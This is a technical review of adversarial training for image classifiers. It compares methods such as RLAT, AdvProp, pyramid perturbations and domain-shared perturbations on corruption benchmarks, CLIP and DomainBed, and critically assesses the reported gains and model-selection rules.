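Pixel distance is a poor guide to how badly a corruption damages an image. In CIFAR-10-C, the average ℓ2 distance for elastic distortion falls from 7.4 to 4.8 as severity rises. Kireev and colleagues tried a perceptual distance called LPIPS, which compares the activations of a network at several layers:

distance² = Σ over layers of (layer weight × squared ℓ2 difference in activations)

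For every family of corruptions except noise, it tracked a standard network's error rate across severities better than ℓ2 distance did.

Finding the worst image within a given LPIPS distance is slow, because the distance itself depends on a neural network. Kireev and colleagues simplify the problem by dropping the requirement that the altered activations correspond to any real image. Their method, RLAT, works as follows:

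1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and the activations of several hidden layers.
2. Rescale each gradient to that layer's own radius.
3. Add all these perturbations at once, and update the weights to lower the resulting loss.

ADA also measures distance by features, but it uses only the last hidden layer and still searches for an actual image.

RLAT reached 84.1% on CIFAR-10-C, against 83.4% for ℓ2 training, and three repeats varied by only 0.2 points. Training with RLAT took 1.8 hours, compared with 1.3 for ℓ2 training and 9.4 for Fast PAT, an earlier perceptual method that reached 80.6%. On the ImageNet subset, RLAT raised average corruption accuracy from 47.5% to 48.8%. But on CIFAR-10-C it did slightly worse than ℓ2 training on fog and contrast, so the new distance did not remove the main weakness. It also did not help with a change of style. Accuracy on paintings,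 sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes was 33.2% with ERM and 33.1% with RLAT.

RLAT combines well with other augmentation. AugMix, which blends several randomly transformed copies of each image, reached 86.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by itself and 88.5% with RLAT. Adding a loss term that keeps predictions consistent across the copies raised these accuracies to 88.6% and 89.6%. AugMix alone beat every purely adversarial method in these tests.

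### Adversarial pre-training

Yi and colleagues also tested whether robustness learned on one dataset carries over to another. They trained ResNet-34 models on ImageNet, with or without adversarial perturbations, then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224×224. The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

| Pre-training | ERM fine-tuning | ℓ2 adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
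| None | 68.59% | 71.89% |
| ERM | 69.69% | 71.87% |
| ℓ2 adversarial | 70.63% | 73.69% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 70.68% | 73.89% |

Adversarial pre-training beat ordinary pre-training by about one point when the fine-tuning was ordinary, and by about two when it was adversarial. The settings otherwise follow the earlier experiment, where the ERM model, without pre-training, scored 57.75% on images of normal size. Enlarging the images therefore seems to have added almost 11 points, far more than any form of pre-training did.

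The accompanying theorem explains little of this gain. It bounds the worst-case loss on the new task by the worst-case loss in pre-training plus 2M times the total variation distance between the two datasets' distributions, where M is an upper limit on the loss. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of images. ImageNet and enlarged CIFAR-10 images hardly overlap, so the distance is close to 1, and the bound is about twice the limit on the loss.

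### Rival methods and recent tests

When a developer can guess the type of corruption, simulating it works better than adversarial training within a norm ball. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) compares adversarial training with methods that use a model of the expected weather to generate training images. As snow became more severe, accuracy fell quickly after both adversarial training and ERM, ending below 70%. It stayed substantially higher with the weather-based methods. Choosing the severity of the simulated snow involved a trade-off similar to choosing the radius, because training on severe snow gained two to three points on the worst images, while training on mild snow gave better calibration on mild ones.

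Training with a learned model that simulates the relevant variation can help even with contrast. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), this raised accuracy by as much as 15 or 20% on some hard shifts, including changes of contrast on traffic signs. It helped little where the baseline was already robust, as with changes of hue on house numbers.

Training on varied transformations can also help when the test corruptions aren't known precisely in advance. Yin and colleagues tested AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, after removing its brightness and contrast operations. The network trained with it averaged 86.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 81.0% for their adversarially trained network, and reached about 95% on both fog and contrast.

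A simpler correction works well if unlabelled corrupted images are available at test time. Many networks standardise their activations using averages from the training data. Schneider and colleagues recalculated those averages on the corrupted images, which raised the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7%. With just eight images at a time, accuracy reached 48.6%.

Researchers still use CIFAR-10-C to compare forms of adversarial training. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) reports that its method beat other adversarially trained models at every corruption severity. Comparing only adversarially trained models can't show whether any of them would beat models trained with varied transformations or well-tuned noise.

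Adversarial training may suit the remaining weakness of large web-trained models. *SwordBench* (2026) tested versions of CLIP and other networks on ImageNet-C and found that only Gaussian and shot noise consistently lowered accuracy across the models. It left out the highest severity, where the corruption often hides the object completely.

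## Mixing clean and perturbed images in large image classifiers

Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on clean images, which most developers care about more than corrupted ones. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) trained EfficientNet-B3, a mid-sized convolutional network, on ImageNet using only PGD images with ε = 4/255. It classified 78.2% of clean images correctly, compared with 81.7% when trained with ERM.

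They suspected that clean and perturbed images differ enough for a network trained on one kind to do badly on the other. As a first test, they trained on perturbed images for 175 epochs, then on clean images. B3 recovered to 81.5%, and the much larger EfficientNet-B7 reached 84.8%, 0.3 points above ERM. Perturbed images could therefore help a large network, but the later clean training may have overwritten some of what it learned from them. Their main method, AdvProp, trains on both kinds at once.

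### Separate normalisation layers

AdvProp minimises the loss on clean images plus the loss on their perturbed copies, which is the half-and-half objective of Goodfellow and colleagues. Its new part concerns batch normalisation, which subtracts each feature's mean over the current batch, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. At test time, the layer uses running averages from training instead of the batch mean and standard deviation.

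*Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) reported that perturbed images produce larger running means and variances than clean ones. Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean images, and mean 1 and standard deviation 2 on perturbed ones. Over an equal mixture, its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 1.66. After shared normalisation, the clean values have mean −0.30 and standard deviation 0.60, while the perturbed values have mean 0.30 and standard deviation 1.21. The next layer receives both distributions. With separate normalisation, the clean and perturbed values each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

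AdvProp therefore gives the network a second, auxiliary set of normalisation layers. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of clean images.
2. Perturb each image with PGD, running the network with the auxiliary layers.
3. Compute the loss on the clean images with the main layers, and the loss on the perturbed images with the auxiliary layers.
4. Add the two losses and update the weights. Both losses affect the convolutions, but each affects only its own normalisation layers.

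At test time the developer discards the auxiliary layers, which add only 0.5% to the number of weights in B7.

### AdvProp results

The table compares AdvProp with ERM on three EfficientNets, from the smallest (B0) to B7. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that are hard to classify. Stylized-ImageNet replaces the texture of each ImageNet photograph with that of a painting but keeps the shapes. For ImageNet-C, the table gives mean corruption error (mCE), which is the error rate relative to that of AlexNet, an early network, so lower is better.

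| Network and training | ImageNet | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-A | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0, ERM | 77.3% | 70.7 | 6.7% | 13.1% |
| B0, AdvProp | 77.6% | 66.2 | 7.1% | 14.6% |
| B3, ERM | 81.7% | 62.9 | 17.9% | 17.8% |
| B3, AdvProp | 81.9% | 57.8 | 18.0% | 21.4% |
| B7, ERM | 84.5% | 59.4 | 37.7% | 21.8% |
| B7, shared layers | 85.1% | 56.0 | 40.4% | 25.1% |
| B7, AdvProp | 85.2% | 52.9 | 44.7% | 26.6% |

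AdvProp's gains on clean images are under one point. Its gains on the shifted test sets are mostly larger, and on ImageNet-A they grow from 0.4 points for B0 to 7.0 for B7. All these networks, including the ERM ones, were also trained with AutoAugment, so AdvProp's gains are in addition to those from ordinary augmentation.

The best attack strength rises with network size. B0 reached 77.6% with one step at ε = 1/255 but only 77.1% with five steps at ε = 4/255, slightly worse than ERM. B7 did best with the stronger attack and reached 85.3% at ε = 6/255. Xie and colleagues suggest that small networks lack the capacity to learn from strong perturbations. They chose the strength for each network by its accuracy on the ImageNet validation images, which slightly inflates the small gains in clean accuracy.

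Attempts to reproduce AdvProp on a smaller network, ResNet-50, have had mixed results. In *Fast AdvProp*, Mei, Han and colleagues (2022) raised clean accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%, with large gains on shifted images. In *EasyRobust*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) got 76.6% on clean images and an mCE of 77.6, compared with 77.0% and 70.8 for the officially released model. Xie and colleagues list an ordinary ResNet-50 at 76.7% clean accuracy and an mCE of 74.8, so the 2025 rerun shows no benefit. Mao and colleagues acknowledge the gap but don't explain it.

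### What the separate layers contribute

When Xie and colleagues removed the auxiliary layers and kept everything else, B0 fell from 77.1% to 76.2% on clean images, well below ERM. B7 lost only 0.1 points on clean images, but the layers mattered more for it on shifted images. Without them, it kept about half of AdvProp's gain on ImageNet-C, two fifths on ImageNet-A and two thirds on Stylized-ImageNet.

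ResNets of every size needed the separate layers. With shared layers, mixing in perturbed images lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points for ResNet-50 and 1.4 points for the much deeper ResNet-200. With separate layers, it raised clean accuracy by 0.4 and 0.8 points, respectively.

Mixing clean and perturbed images lowered clean accuracy in earlier ImageNet experiments, such as those of Kurakin and colleagues. Xie and colleagues point out that those experiments used weaker networks and a perturbation radius of 16/255, four times the radius in their own work. Both choices would make it harder for one set of layers to handle both clean and perturbed images.

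Later work disputes why separate layers help. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) found that clean and perturbed images can share batch statistics, provided each kind has its own learned scale and offset. This also worked with layer and group normalisation, which don't use batch statistics. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the gap between clean and perturbed images is not very large, and that the scale and offset determine how robust the network is at test time. Mixed statistics are therefore probably not the main problem. More plausibly, the extra parameters let one set of convolutions serve two slightly different classifiers, one accurate on clean images and one resistant to attack.

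Separate layers don't always produce a gain. In medical imaging, *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2020) found that these layers prevented adversarial training from reducing diagnostic accuracy, but the result was no better than ordinary training.

### Perturbing an image at several scales

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into small squares and processes them as a sequence. It has no batch normalisation, so AdvProp doesn't apply to it directly. In *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance* (2022), Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues kept the mixture of clean and perturbed images but changed the perturbation.

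With a large ε, an adversary that can change every pixel freely can destroy the object, whereas a change in brightness can move an image just as far and leave it recognisable. Pyramid perturbations combine small, free changes with large, constrained ones:

x′ = clip(x + Σ mₛ · clip_ε(δₛ))

The sum runs over scales s. At scale s, all the pixels in an s×s square share one value per colour channel. The inner clip limits that value to ε = 6/255, the multiplier mₛ then enlarges it, and the outer clip keeps the image within its normal range. The three default levels are:

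- squares of 32×32 pixels, with a multiplier of 20 and so a bound of 120/255;
- squares of 16×16 pixels, with a multiplier of 10 and a bound of 60/255;
- single pixels, with a multiplier of 1 and a bound of 6/255.

For a 224×224 image, the two coarser levels together have 735 adjustable values, while the pixel level has 150,528. The adversary can darken or tint whole patches but can change fine detail only faintly, except where it brightens an area to pure white.

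PGD optimises all three levels together. It lowers the loss for a random label instead of raising the loss for the correct one, because ViTs otherwise showed strong label leaking.

The table gives results for ViT-B/16, a standard mid-sized ViT, trained on ImageNet. ImageNet-R contains cartoons, graphics and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings with little texture or colour. All the models were trained with ordinary random augmentation.

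| Added perturbation | ImageNet | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 52.5 | 17.5% | 38.2% | 29.1% |
| Random, pixels | 79.7% | 52.8 | 17.8% | 39.0% | 29.3% |
| Random, pyramid | 80.1% | 52.5 | 19.2% | 39.8% | 30.3% |
| Adversarial, pixels | 80.4% | 47.7 | 19.2% | 45.4% | 34.4% |
| Adversarial, pyramid | 81.7% | 45.0 | 23.0% | 47.7% | 36.8% |
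| Adversarial, pyramid, unmatched dropout | 79.4% | 54.7 | 14.1% | 52.3% | 40.3% |

Pyramid training gained 9.4 points on ImageNet-R and 7.7 on ImageNet-Sketch, which test changes of style rather than damage to the image. Pixel perturbations alone provided about three quarters of the gain on ImageNet-R and over two thirds of the gain on ImageNet-Sketch. The coarser levels mattered most for clean accuracy, which rose by 0.5 points with pixel perturbations and 1.8 with the full pyramid.

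Random pyramids helped very little, so searching for a harmful perturbation was important here. Random pyramids might do better with a larger size chosen separately for them, as random noise did in the tests of Kireev and colleagues.

Pyramid perturbations have most of their energy at low frequencies. The network trained on them was more robust to low-frequency noise than the one trained on pixel perturbations, so pyramid perturbations may reduce the weakness in fog that small pixel perturbations cause.

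The advantage of pyramid perturbations over pixel perturbations varies with the architecture. For MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention, pixel perturbations lowered clean accuracy from 78.3% to 77.2%, while pyramid perturbations raised it to 79.3%. On a ResNet-50 with separate normalisation layers, pyramid perturbations beat pixel perturbations by only 0.1 points on clean images and 1.6 on ImageNet-R. On a ViT that first converts the image into discrete codes, pixel perturbations did better on ImageNet-R, at 48.0% against 46.7%.

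### Matched dropout

ViT training usually includes dropout and stochastic depth, which skips random layers. Adversarial training normally turns both off for the perturbed images. The clean images then update a random part of the network at each step, while the perturbed images update all of it. Because the whole network runs at test time, Herrmann and colleagues argue that this favours accuracy on perturbed images over accuracy on clean ones. They propose using the same random choice of units and layers for a clean image, for the search that perturbs it, and for training on the perturbed copy.

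As the last two rows of the table show, matching gained 8.9 points on ImageNet-A and 2.3 on clean images, enough to avoid a loss on the latter. But it gave up part of the gain on changes of style, losing 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.5 on ImageNet-Sketch. A developer who expected drawings would do better with unmatched dropout and could accept the lower clean accuracy.

### Training cost and cheaper variants

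Each PGD step takes one forward and backward pass through the network, and training on the clean and perturbed copies takes two more. Training with five steps therefore takes seven passes per image, compared with one for ERM. Longer ordinary training did not improve Herrmann and colleagues' ViT, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain its gains from adversarial training.

Mei and colleagues tested what AdvProp achieves on a fixed budget, using ResNet-50. Their ImageNet-C errors are on a different scale from the mCE figures above.

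| Training | Cost | ImageNet | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1× | 76.2% | 58.5 | 36.3% |
| AdvProp, five steps | 7× | 77.0% | 52.0 | 42.3% |
| AdvProp, one step | 3× | 77.5% | 54.3 | 39.5% |
| AdvProp, five steps, fewer epochs | 1× | 66.8% | 66.2 | 31.7% |
| AdvProp, one step, fewer epochs | 1× | 73.9% | 59.6 | 36.5% |
| Fast AdvProp | 1× | 76.5% | 56.4 | 38.2% |

Cutting the number of epochs made AdvProp worse than ERM on clean images. Fast AdvProp instead perturbs only a small share of the images, uses one gradient step, and computes the gradients for the perturbation and for the weights in the same pass. At first this caused label leaking, because batch normalisation lets information pass between images in a batch. Shuffling which images the network normalises together stopped the leaking. Fast AdvProp keeps about a third of the full method's gain on ImageNet-C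 and ImageNet-R with no extra compute.

*Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (Chiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) replaced the separate perturbation for each image with one universal pyramid. The backward pass that updates the weights also supplies the gradient for the pyramid, so the method needs two passes in total. On eight GPUs, a small ViT took 12.7 hours to train with ERM, 26.6 with the universal pyramid and 88.9 with five-step sample-wise pyramids.

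The universal pyramid was at least as good as five-step training on clean images but weaker on most shifts. On ImageNet-R, accuracy was 33.7% with ERM, 37.1% with a universal pyramid at ε = 12/255, and 38.6% with five-step training. The universal perturbation needed the pyramid's coarse levels, since a universal pixel perturbation slightly lowered clean accuracy.

Chiang and colleagues also found that adversarial pyramids improve clean accuracy much less when ordinary augmentation is strong. With only cropping and flipping, the universal pyramid raised accuracy from 72.9% to 74.9%, and sample-wise pyramids raised it to 74.8%. With strong augmentation, ERM reached about 79.8%, and each method added at most 0.4 points. This ERM baseline is as accurate as Herrmann and colleagues' larger ViT-B/16, so some of their 1.8-point gain might disappear with a better-tuned baseline.

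### Networks pre-trained on larger datasets

With more training data, perturbations improve accuracy on clean images less, but they can keep most of their benefit on shifted images. Herrmann and colleagues pre-trained ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, and then fine-tuned it on clean ImageNet images. Pyramid perturbations during pre-training raised clean accuracy by 0.9 points, from 84.4% to 85.4%, and raised accuracy by 4.9 points on ImageNet-R and 7.2 on ImageNet-Sketch. In the nearest comparison without ImageNet-21K, the gains were 1.8, 8.5 and 8.6 points, respectively.

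These gains are small compared with those from web-scale data. Mao and colleagues' 2025 benchmark includes two ViT-B/16 networks with similar clean accuracy. One was trained on ImageNet with adversarial changes to discrete image codes and scored 49.6% on ImageNet-R and 36.5% on ImageNet-Sketch. The other, a CLIP model fine-tuned without perturbations and then averaged with its original weights, scored 79.1% and 53.6%. CLIP's training data already contain many drawings, so these test sets are much less of a shift for it.

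Adversarial fine-tuning usually lowers CLIP's accuracy on clean images. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) lists six versions of CLIP that were fine-tuned with other researchers' methods on perturbed images from Tiny ImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet. Their accuracy on clean ImageNet images ranged from 27.8% to 48.8%, compared with 59.7% for the original CLIP.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, blame such losses on overfitting to a small dataset. They instead trained a CLIP-style model, ΔCLIP, on perturbed images from the start, using about a billion captioned web images. To save compute, they used small images and two PGD steps for most of the training. The table compares ΔCLIP's scores on clean images with those of OpenAI's CLIP and two versions of CLIP fine-tuned on perturbed ImageNet images with a method called FARE.

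| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (L/14) | 75.5% | 70.8% | 87.8% | 59.6% |
| CLIP, FARE at ε = 2/255 | 74.5% | 40.6% | 85.5% | 59.7% |
| CLIP, FARE at ε = 4/255 | 70.8% | 23.7% | 80.2% | 56.7% |
| ΔCLIP (H/14) | 74.8% | 46.1% | 91.3% | 68.3% |

ΔCLIP nearly matches CLIP on ImageNet and beats it on renditions and sketches, though it is far behind on ImageNet-A. This is good evidence that adversarial training at web scale need not ruin clean accuracy, but not that it produces a gain like AdvProp's. ΔCLIP is a larger network than CLIP, trained on different images and with additional synthetic captions. Wang and colleagues did not train the same network on clean images, so those differences could explain all of ΔCLIP's lead on sketches.

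*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) gives evidence that the fine-tuning data matter. Fine-tuning CLIP on perturbed ImageNet images with the kind of image-caption matching loss used in its pretraining did not improve clean accuracy or robustness to attack over earlier methods. Using the same loss on perturbed web images with their real captions made CLIP considerably more robust to attack.

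## Tests on natural domain shifts and spurious features

Adversarial training does much less well on natural domain shifts than on image corruptions, which leave a photograph's subject and setting unchanged. Natural shifts can change the setting, for example when the camera moves to another forest or a cow is photographed on a beach. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors*, tested adversarial training on the DomainBed benchmark, where ordinary training is hard to beat.

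### DomainBed and the choice of settings

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed because researchers had been comparing methods with different networks, data splits and tuning. DomainBed includes PACS, OfficeHome, VLCS, DomainNet, Terra Incognita (photographs of wild animals from automatic cameras in several places) and two versions of MNIST, one with rotated digits and one with coloured digits. In each test, a model is trained on all but one of a dataset's domains and tested on the remaining one. This is easier than single-source domain generalisation, because the model sees several domains during training.

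Every method has settings, such as the learning rate, that someone must choose without knowing the target. DomainBed offers three rules for choosing them:

- Training-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the source domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation holds out each source domain in turn, picks the settings that do best on the held-out domains, and retrains on all of them.
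- Test-domain validation picks the model that does best on images from the target domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to benchmark, since it uses the data that are supposed to be unseen.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compared empirical risk minimisation (ERM) with eight other methods on seven datasets, training 45,900 networks in total. ERM's average accuracy was 67.0%, 63.8% and 68.9% under three model-selection rules. The best other method under each rule averaged 67.2%, 64.7% and 69.4%, less than a point higher than ERM. None of the eight methods used adversarial input perturbations.

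The rule can matter a lot on Colored MNIST. Images are labelled by whether the digit is below five, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a model that uses only the digit's shape can't exceed about 75% accuracy. Colour agrees with the label for 90% of images in one domain, 80% in the second and 10% in the third. A model trained on the first two does best there by using colour, and then scores about 10% on the third. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three choices of target domain, for ERM and invariant risk minimisation (IRM). IRM looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every domain.

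| Selection rule | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test-domain validation | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM leads by almost 12 points when the developer can use target data to select the model, by only about two with leave-one-domain-out selection, and not at all with training-domain validation.

Training-domain validation also tends to favour a small adversarial radius, even where a larger one would do better on the target, because a larger radius usually lowers accuracy on the source. In *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022) varied the radius and step size of a method that adds the same perturbation to every image in a domain. They tested it on NICO, a set of object photographs grouped by context, such as "on grass".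 Test accuracy ranged from 64.6% to 72.6%, a spread slightly larger than the gap between the best and worst of the 18 methods they compared. Their headline score comes from the range of settings that did best on the test images in this sweep, so it is probably a little too high.

### Sample-wise adversarial training

Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on PACS, OfficeHome, VLCS and NICO, with the radius fixed at 0.1. They used training-domain validation for the first three datasets and, for NICO, a validation domain that was neither source nor target. They trained the NICO networks from scratch because NICO's images overlap heavily with ImageNet's. The table also includes their two remedies, MAT and LDAT. The ± figures are standard errors over three repetitions.

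| Training | PACS | OfficeHome | VLCS | NICO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.7 ± 0.3% | 62.1 ± 0.1% | 74.4 ± 1.0% | 73.2 ± 1.9% | 72.9% |
| Sample-wise adversarial | 82.6 ± 0.4% | 62.1 ± 0.3% | 76.2 ± 0.3% | 69.7 ± 1.6% | 72.7% |
| MAT | 82.3 ± 0.5% | 64.5 ± 2.1% | 74.6 ± 0.8% | 74.2 ± 1.5% | 73.9% |
| LDAT | 82.6 ± 0.5% | 61.0 ± 0.9% | 75.3 ± 0.3% | 74.4 ± 1.6% | 73.3% |

Sample-wise training made almost no difference on average, because a loss of 3.5 points on NICO offset gains on PACS and VLCS. PACS mainly tests new styles, while NICO tests new pairings of object and context, so a model that has learned to recognise an object by its surroundings will fail on NICO.

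The loss on NICO is only about 1.4 times its standard error, which is weak evidence by itself. But sample-wise training also lost 2.5 points on NICO when Wang and colleagues fixed all the settings in advance. Xin and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Wang's, found a loss of 1.6 points. The harm seems fairly likely to be real, though small.

### Sharing one perturbation across a domain

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to sample-wise perturbations, which are chosen freely for each image and can damage the object as easily as the background. Backgrounds such as grass and snow often repeat within a domain, so a perturbation that has to work on every image in the domain should fit the background better than it fits any one animal.

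Their first remedy is MAT, short for multiple-perturbation adversarial training:

1. For each source domain, create between 5 and 20 random perturbations inside an ℓ2 ball, with weights that sum to 1.
2. Draw a batch of images from one domain, and add the weighted average of that domain's perturbations to all of them.
3. Take one gradient step on the perturbations and their weights to raise the average loss, and project each perturbation back into the ball.
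4. Add the new weighted average to the same images, and update the network to lower the loss.

The perturbations carry over from batch to batch, so they gradually adapt to the domain.

The second remedy, LDAT, keeps one perturbation per domain and restricts its form. The perturbation for each colour channel is the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. For a 224×224 image and an inner dimension of 10, each channel has 4,480 adjustable numbers instead of 50,176, and every row of the perturbation is a weighted sum of the same 10 rows. This form can represent stripes, grids and smooth gradients more easily than the outline of a particular cat.

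MAT applies a weighted average of several perturbations. Because a weighted average of points in a ball is also in that ball, a single shared perturbation could match the one MAT applies at any moment. Using several perturbations can therefore affect only how the search proceeds.

The gains are also hard to distinguish from noise. MAT beat ERM by one point on average, but more than half of that came from OfficeHome, where MAT's standard error was 2.1 points. On NICO, MAT and LDAT gained 1.0 and 1.2 points, less than the standard error of any method. Wang and colleagues used test accuracy on PACS to narrow the range of settings for MAT.

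The small size of the perturbations is another reason for doubt. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 0.1, spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image, changes each value by about 0.07 of one brightness level out of 255. A sample-wise perturbation of that length can still have some effect because it is fitted to a single image. A shared perturbation has to raise the average loss over thousands of images, and such a faint pattern seems unlikely to stop a network from detecting a lawn.

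Larger shared perturbations don't clearly help either. Wang and colleagues report that accuracy on NICO fell sharply with large sample-wise perturbations but not with large shared ones. In the sweep by Xin and colleagues, however, accuracy never exceeded 67.9% when shared perturbations had a radius above 1.

### The large gain on Colored MNIST

On Colored MNIST, MAT scored 65.4 ± 8.1%, LDAT 52.5 ± 5.4%, sample-wise adversarial training 29.1% and ERM 28.1%. These are by far the largest differences in the paper, and they raise MAT's five-dataset average well above ERM's. But Wang and colleagues chose these models by their accuracy on the test domain. They say that this widens the gaps between methods and that the gaps are only marginal with training-domain validation.

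The comparison is also uneven because MAT and LDAT could use any radius from 0.1 to 100, while the published settings list no radius search for sample-wise training. The label has only two values, so guessing would score 50%. LDAT scores barely above that, and ERM scores below it because the colours have reversed.

Xin and colleagues report results under both selection rules for their own method, domain-wise adversarial training (DAT), which uses a single perturbation per domain. With test-domain validation, DAT averaged 68.4% over the three targets and ERM averaged 58.5%. With training-domain validation, the realistic rule, the averages were 52.1% and 52.0%. On the domain with reversed colours, DAT scored 10.2% with training-domain validation and 47.5% with test-domain validation, which is still slightly worse than guessing. At best, shared perturbations make it possible to train a model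 that relies less on colour. A developer without target data could not identify that model, because the model that relies on colour does better on every image available.

### Cows, camels and the size of the background

Wang and colleagues analyse a simple version of the cow-and-camel problem, in which each picture consists of two numbers. The animal feature is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The background feature is +s for grass and −s for sand, and it matches the animal with probability p. The model is linear, and its loss is exp(−margin).

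Under ERM, the best weight for the background is ln(p/(1 − p))/(2s), where s is the background's strength. A fainter background gets a proportionally larger weight, so with p = 0.9 the background moves the score up or down by 1.10 whatever its strength.

Now let a sample-wise ℓ∞ adversary move both features by up to ε. Setting the derivative of the worst-case loss to zero gives a new best weight:

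(1/(2s)) ln[p(s − ε) / ((1 − p)(s + ε))]

The best weight is zero whenever (2p − 1)s is less than ε. The quantity (2p − 1)s is how far the background feature points towards the correct label on average. With ε = 0.03 and p = 0.9:

- A faint background cue of strength 0.03 has an average of 0.024, so adversarial training removes it completely.
- A plainly visible background of strength 0.3 has an average of 0.24, and its effect on the score falls only from 1.10 to 1.00.

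A cue of strength 0.1 survives at p = 0.9 but disappears if p is below 0.65. Removing the visible background at p = 0.9 would require an ε above 0.24. The animal would survive that ε because it has a strength of 1 in this example, but in real photographs an animal often differs from its surroundings by no more than grass differs from sand.

Wang and colleagues also support shared perturbations with a theorem that gives a lower bound on the model's reliance on the background, and a condition under which this bound does not keep rising with p. A lower bound can't show that reliance is small, since the true value may be far higher. The condition also fails for small perturbations. Under the theorem's assumptions, the perturbation must be at least about 80% as strong as the background, but the paper describes the ratio of the two as close to zero.

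### When shared perturbations might remove a background

Xin and colleagues offer a different argument, starting from the penalties that adversarial training approximately adds to the ordinary loss. The penalty for sample-wise ℓ2 training is ε times the average length of the loss gradient over the images, while the penalty for DAT is ε times the length of the average gradient. Gradients that point in different directions on different images cancel in the DAT penalty, so only a direction common to the whole domain counts.

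They relate this penalty to IRM's, which also averages over each domain but weights the images differently. The relationship is loose, because the two penalties match exactly only when each domain contains a single image, the perturbation is a multiple of that image, and the network has no constant terms.

In a linear logistic model, DAT's penalty does not specifically target reliance on backgrounds. It equals ε‖w‖₂ times the gap between the actual share of cows in the domain and the average predicted probability of "cow". Suppose 90% of the pictures on grass show cows, and the model ignores the animal and gives each picture a 90% probability of "cow". The gap is then zero, so DAT adds no penalty even though the model relies entirely on the background. Sample-wise training would add a penalty of 0.18ε‖w‖₂.

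If shared perturbations remove backgrounds, they must do so through the nonlinear behaviour of deep networks. Xin and colleagues cite earlier evidence that universal perturbations occupy a small set of directions, which they argue suits backgrounds that repeat. To test this, they replaced the background of each training image with one from another image of the same class, then tested on images with random backgrounds. DAT scored 72.6% and ERM 71.9%. The difference favours DAT, but it is small and the paper gives no margin of error.

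The table shows their main comparison. The Colored MNIST column uses test-domain validation.

| Training | Colored MNIST | NICO | PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.5% | 72.1% | 81.5% | 42.6% |
| Sample-wise adversarial | 57.9% | 70.5% | 82.0% | 42.6% |
| One universal perturbation | 58.7% | 69.1% | 80.7% | 41.9% |
| Method of Sinha et al. | 57.9% | 68.2% | 80.4% | 26.1% |
| ADA | 56.3% | 69.5% | 80.2% | 41.2% |
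| DAT | 68.4% | 72.6% | 82.0% | 42.7% |

DAT beat ERM by an average of 0.4 points when Colored MNIST was excluded. In a wider test on six DomainBed datasets, with models chosen using data from the source domains, DAT averaged 71.2% and ERM 70.9%. CORAL, a method that matches simple feature statistics across domains, averaged 71.8%.

### ADA with several source domains, and with one

ADA scored below ERM on all four datasets, by between 1.3 and 2.6 points. Wang and colleagues found a larger gap on NICO, where ADA scored 66.6% and ERM 73.2%, though they used only five gradient steps per image instead of the original 15.

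*Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization*, by contrast, trained on a single source domain and reports that ADA beat ERM by 3.3 points on PACS. One plausible explanation is that ADA's artificial images help when a model has seen only one domain, but mostly interfere with learning when the training data already has real variety.

With only one source domain, DAT shares one perturbation across the whole training set, and this helped little. Xin and colleagues found gains over ERM of 0.1 to 1.2 points on their four datasets, all smaller than the variation between runs. When trained on 10,000 MNIST digits, DAT averaged 52.1%, compared with 49.3% for ERM and the 54.6% that other researchers reported for ADA.

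Wang and colleagues report a far better single-source result, but it is hard to believe. Averaged over the four choices of source domain in PACS, MAT scored 81.0%, only 1.3 points below its score with three source domains. A network trained with MAT on sketches alone supposedly classified 93.3% of photographs correctly, compared with 56.4% for DAT, a nearly identical method. The MAT figures look like those of networks trained on several domains, so the most likely explanation is a mistake in the protocol. The appendix that reports them includes no ERM baseline.

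### When adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds

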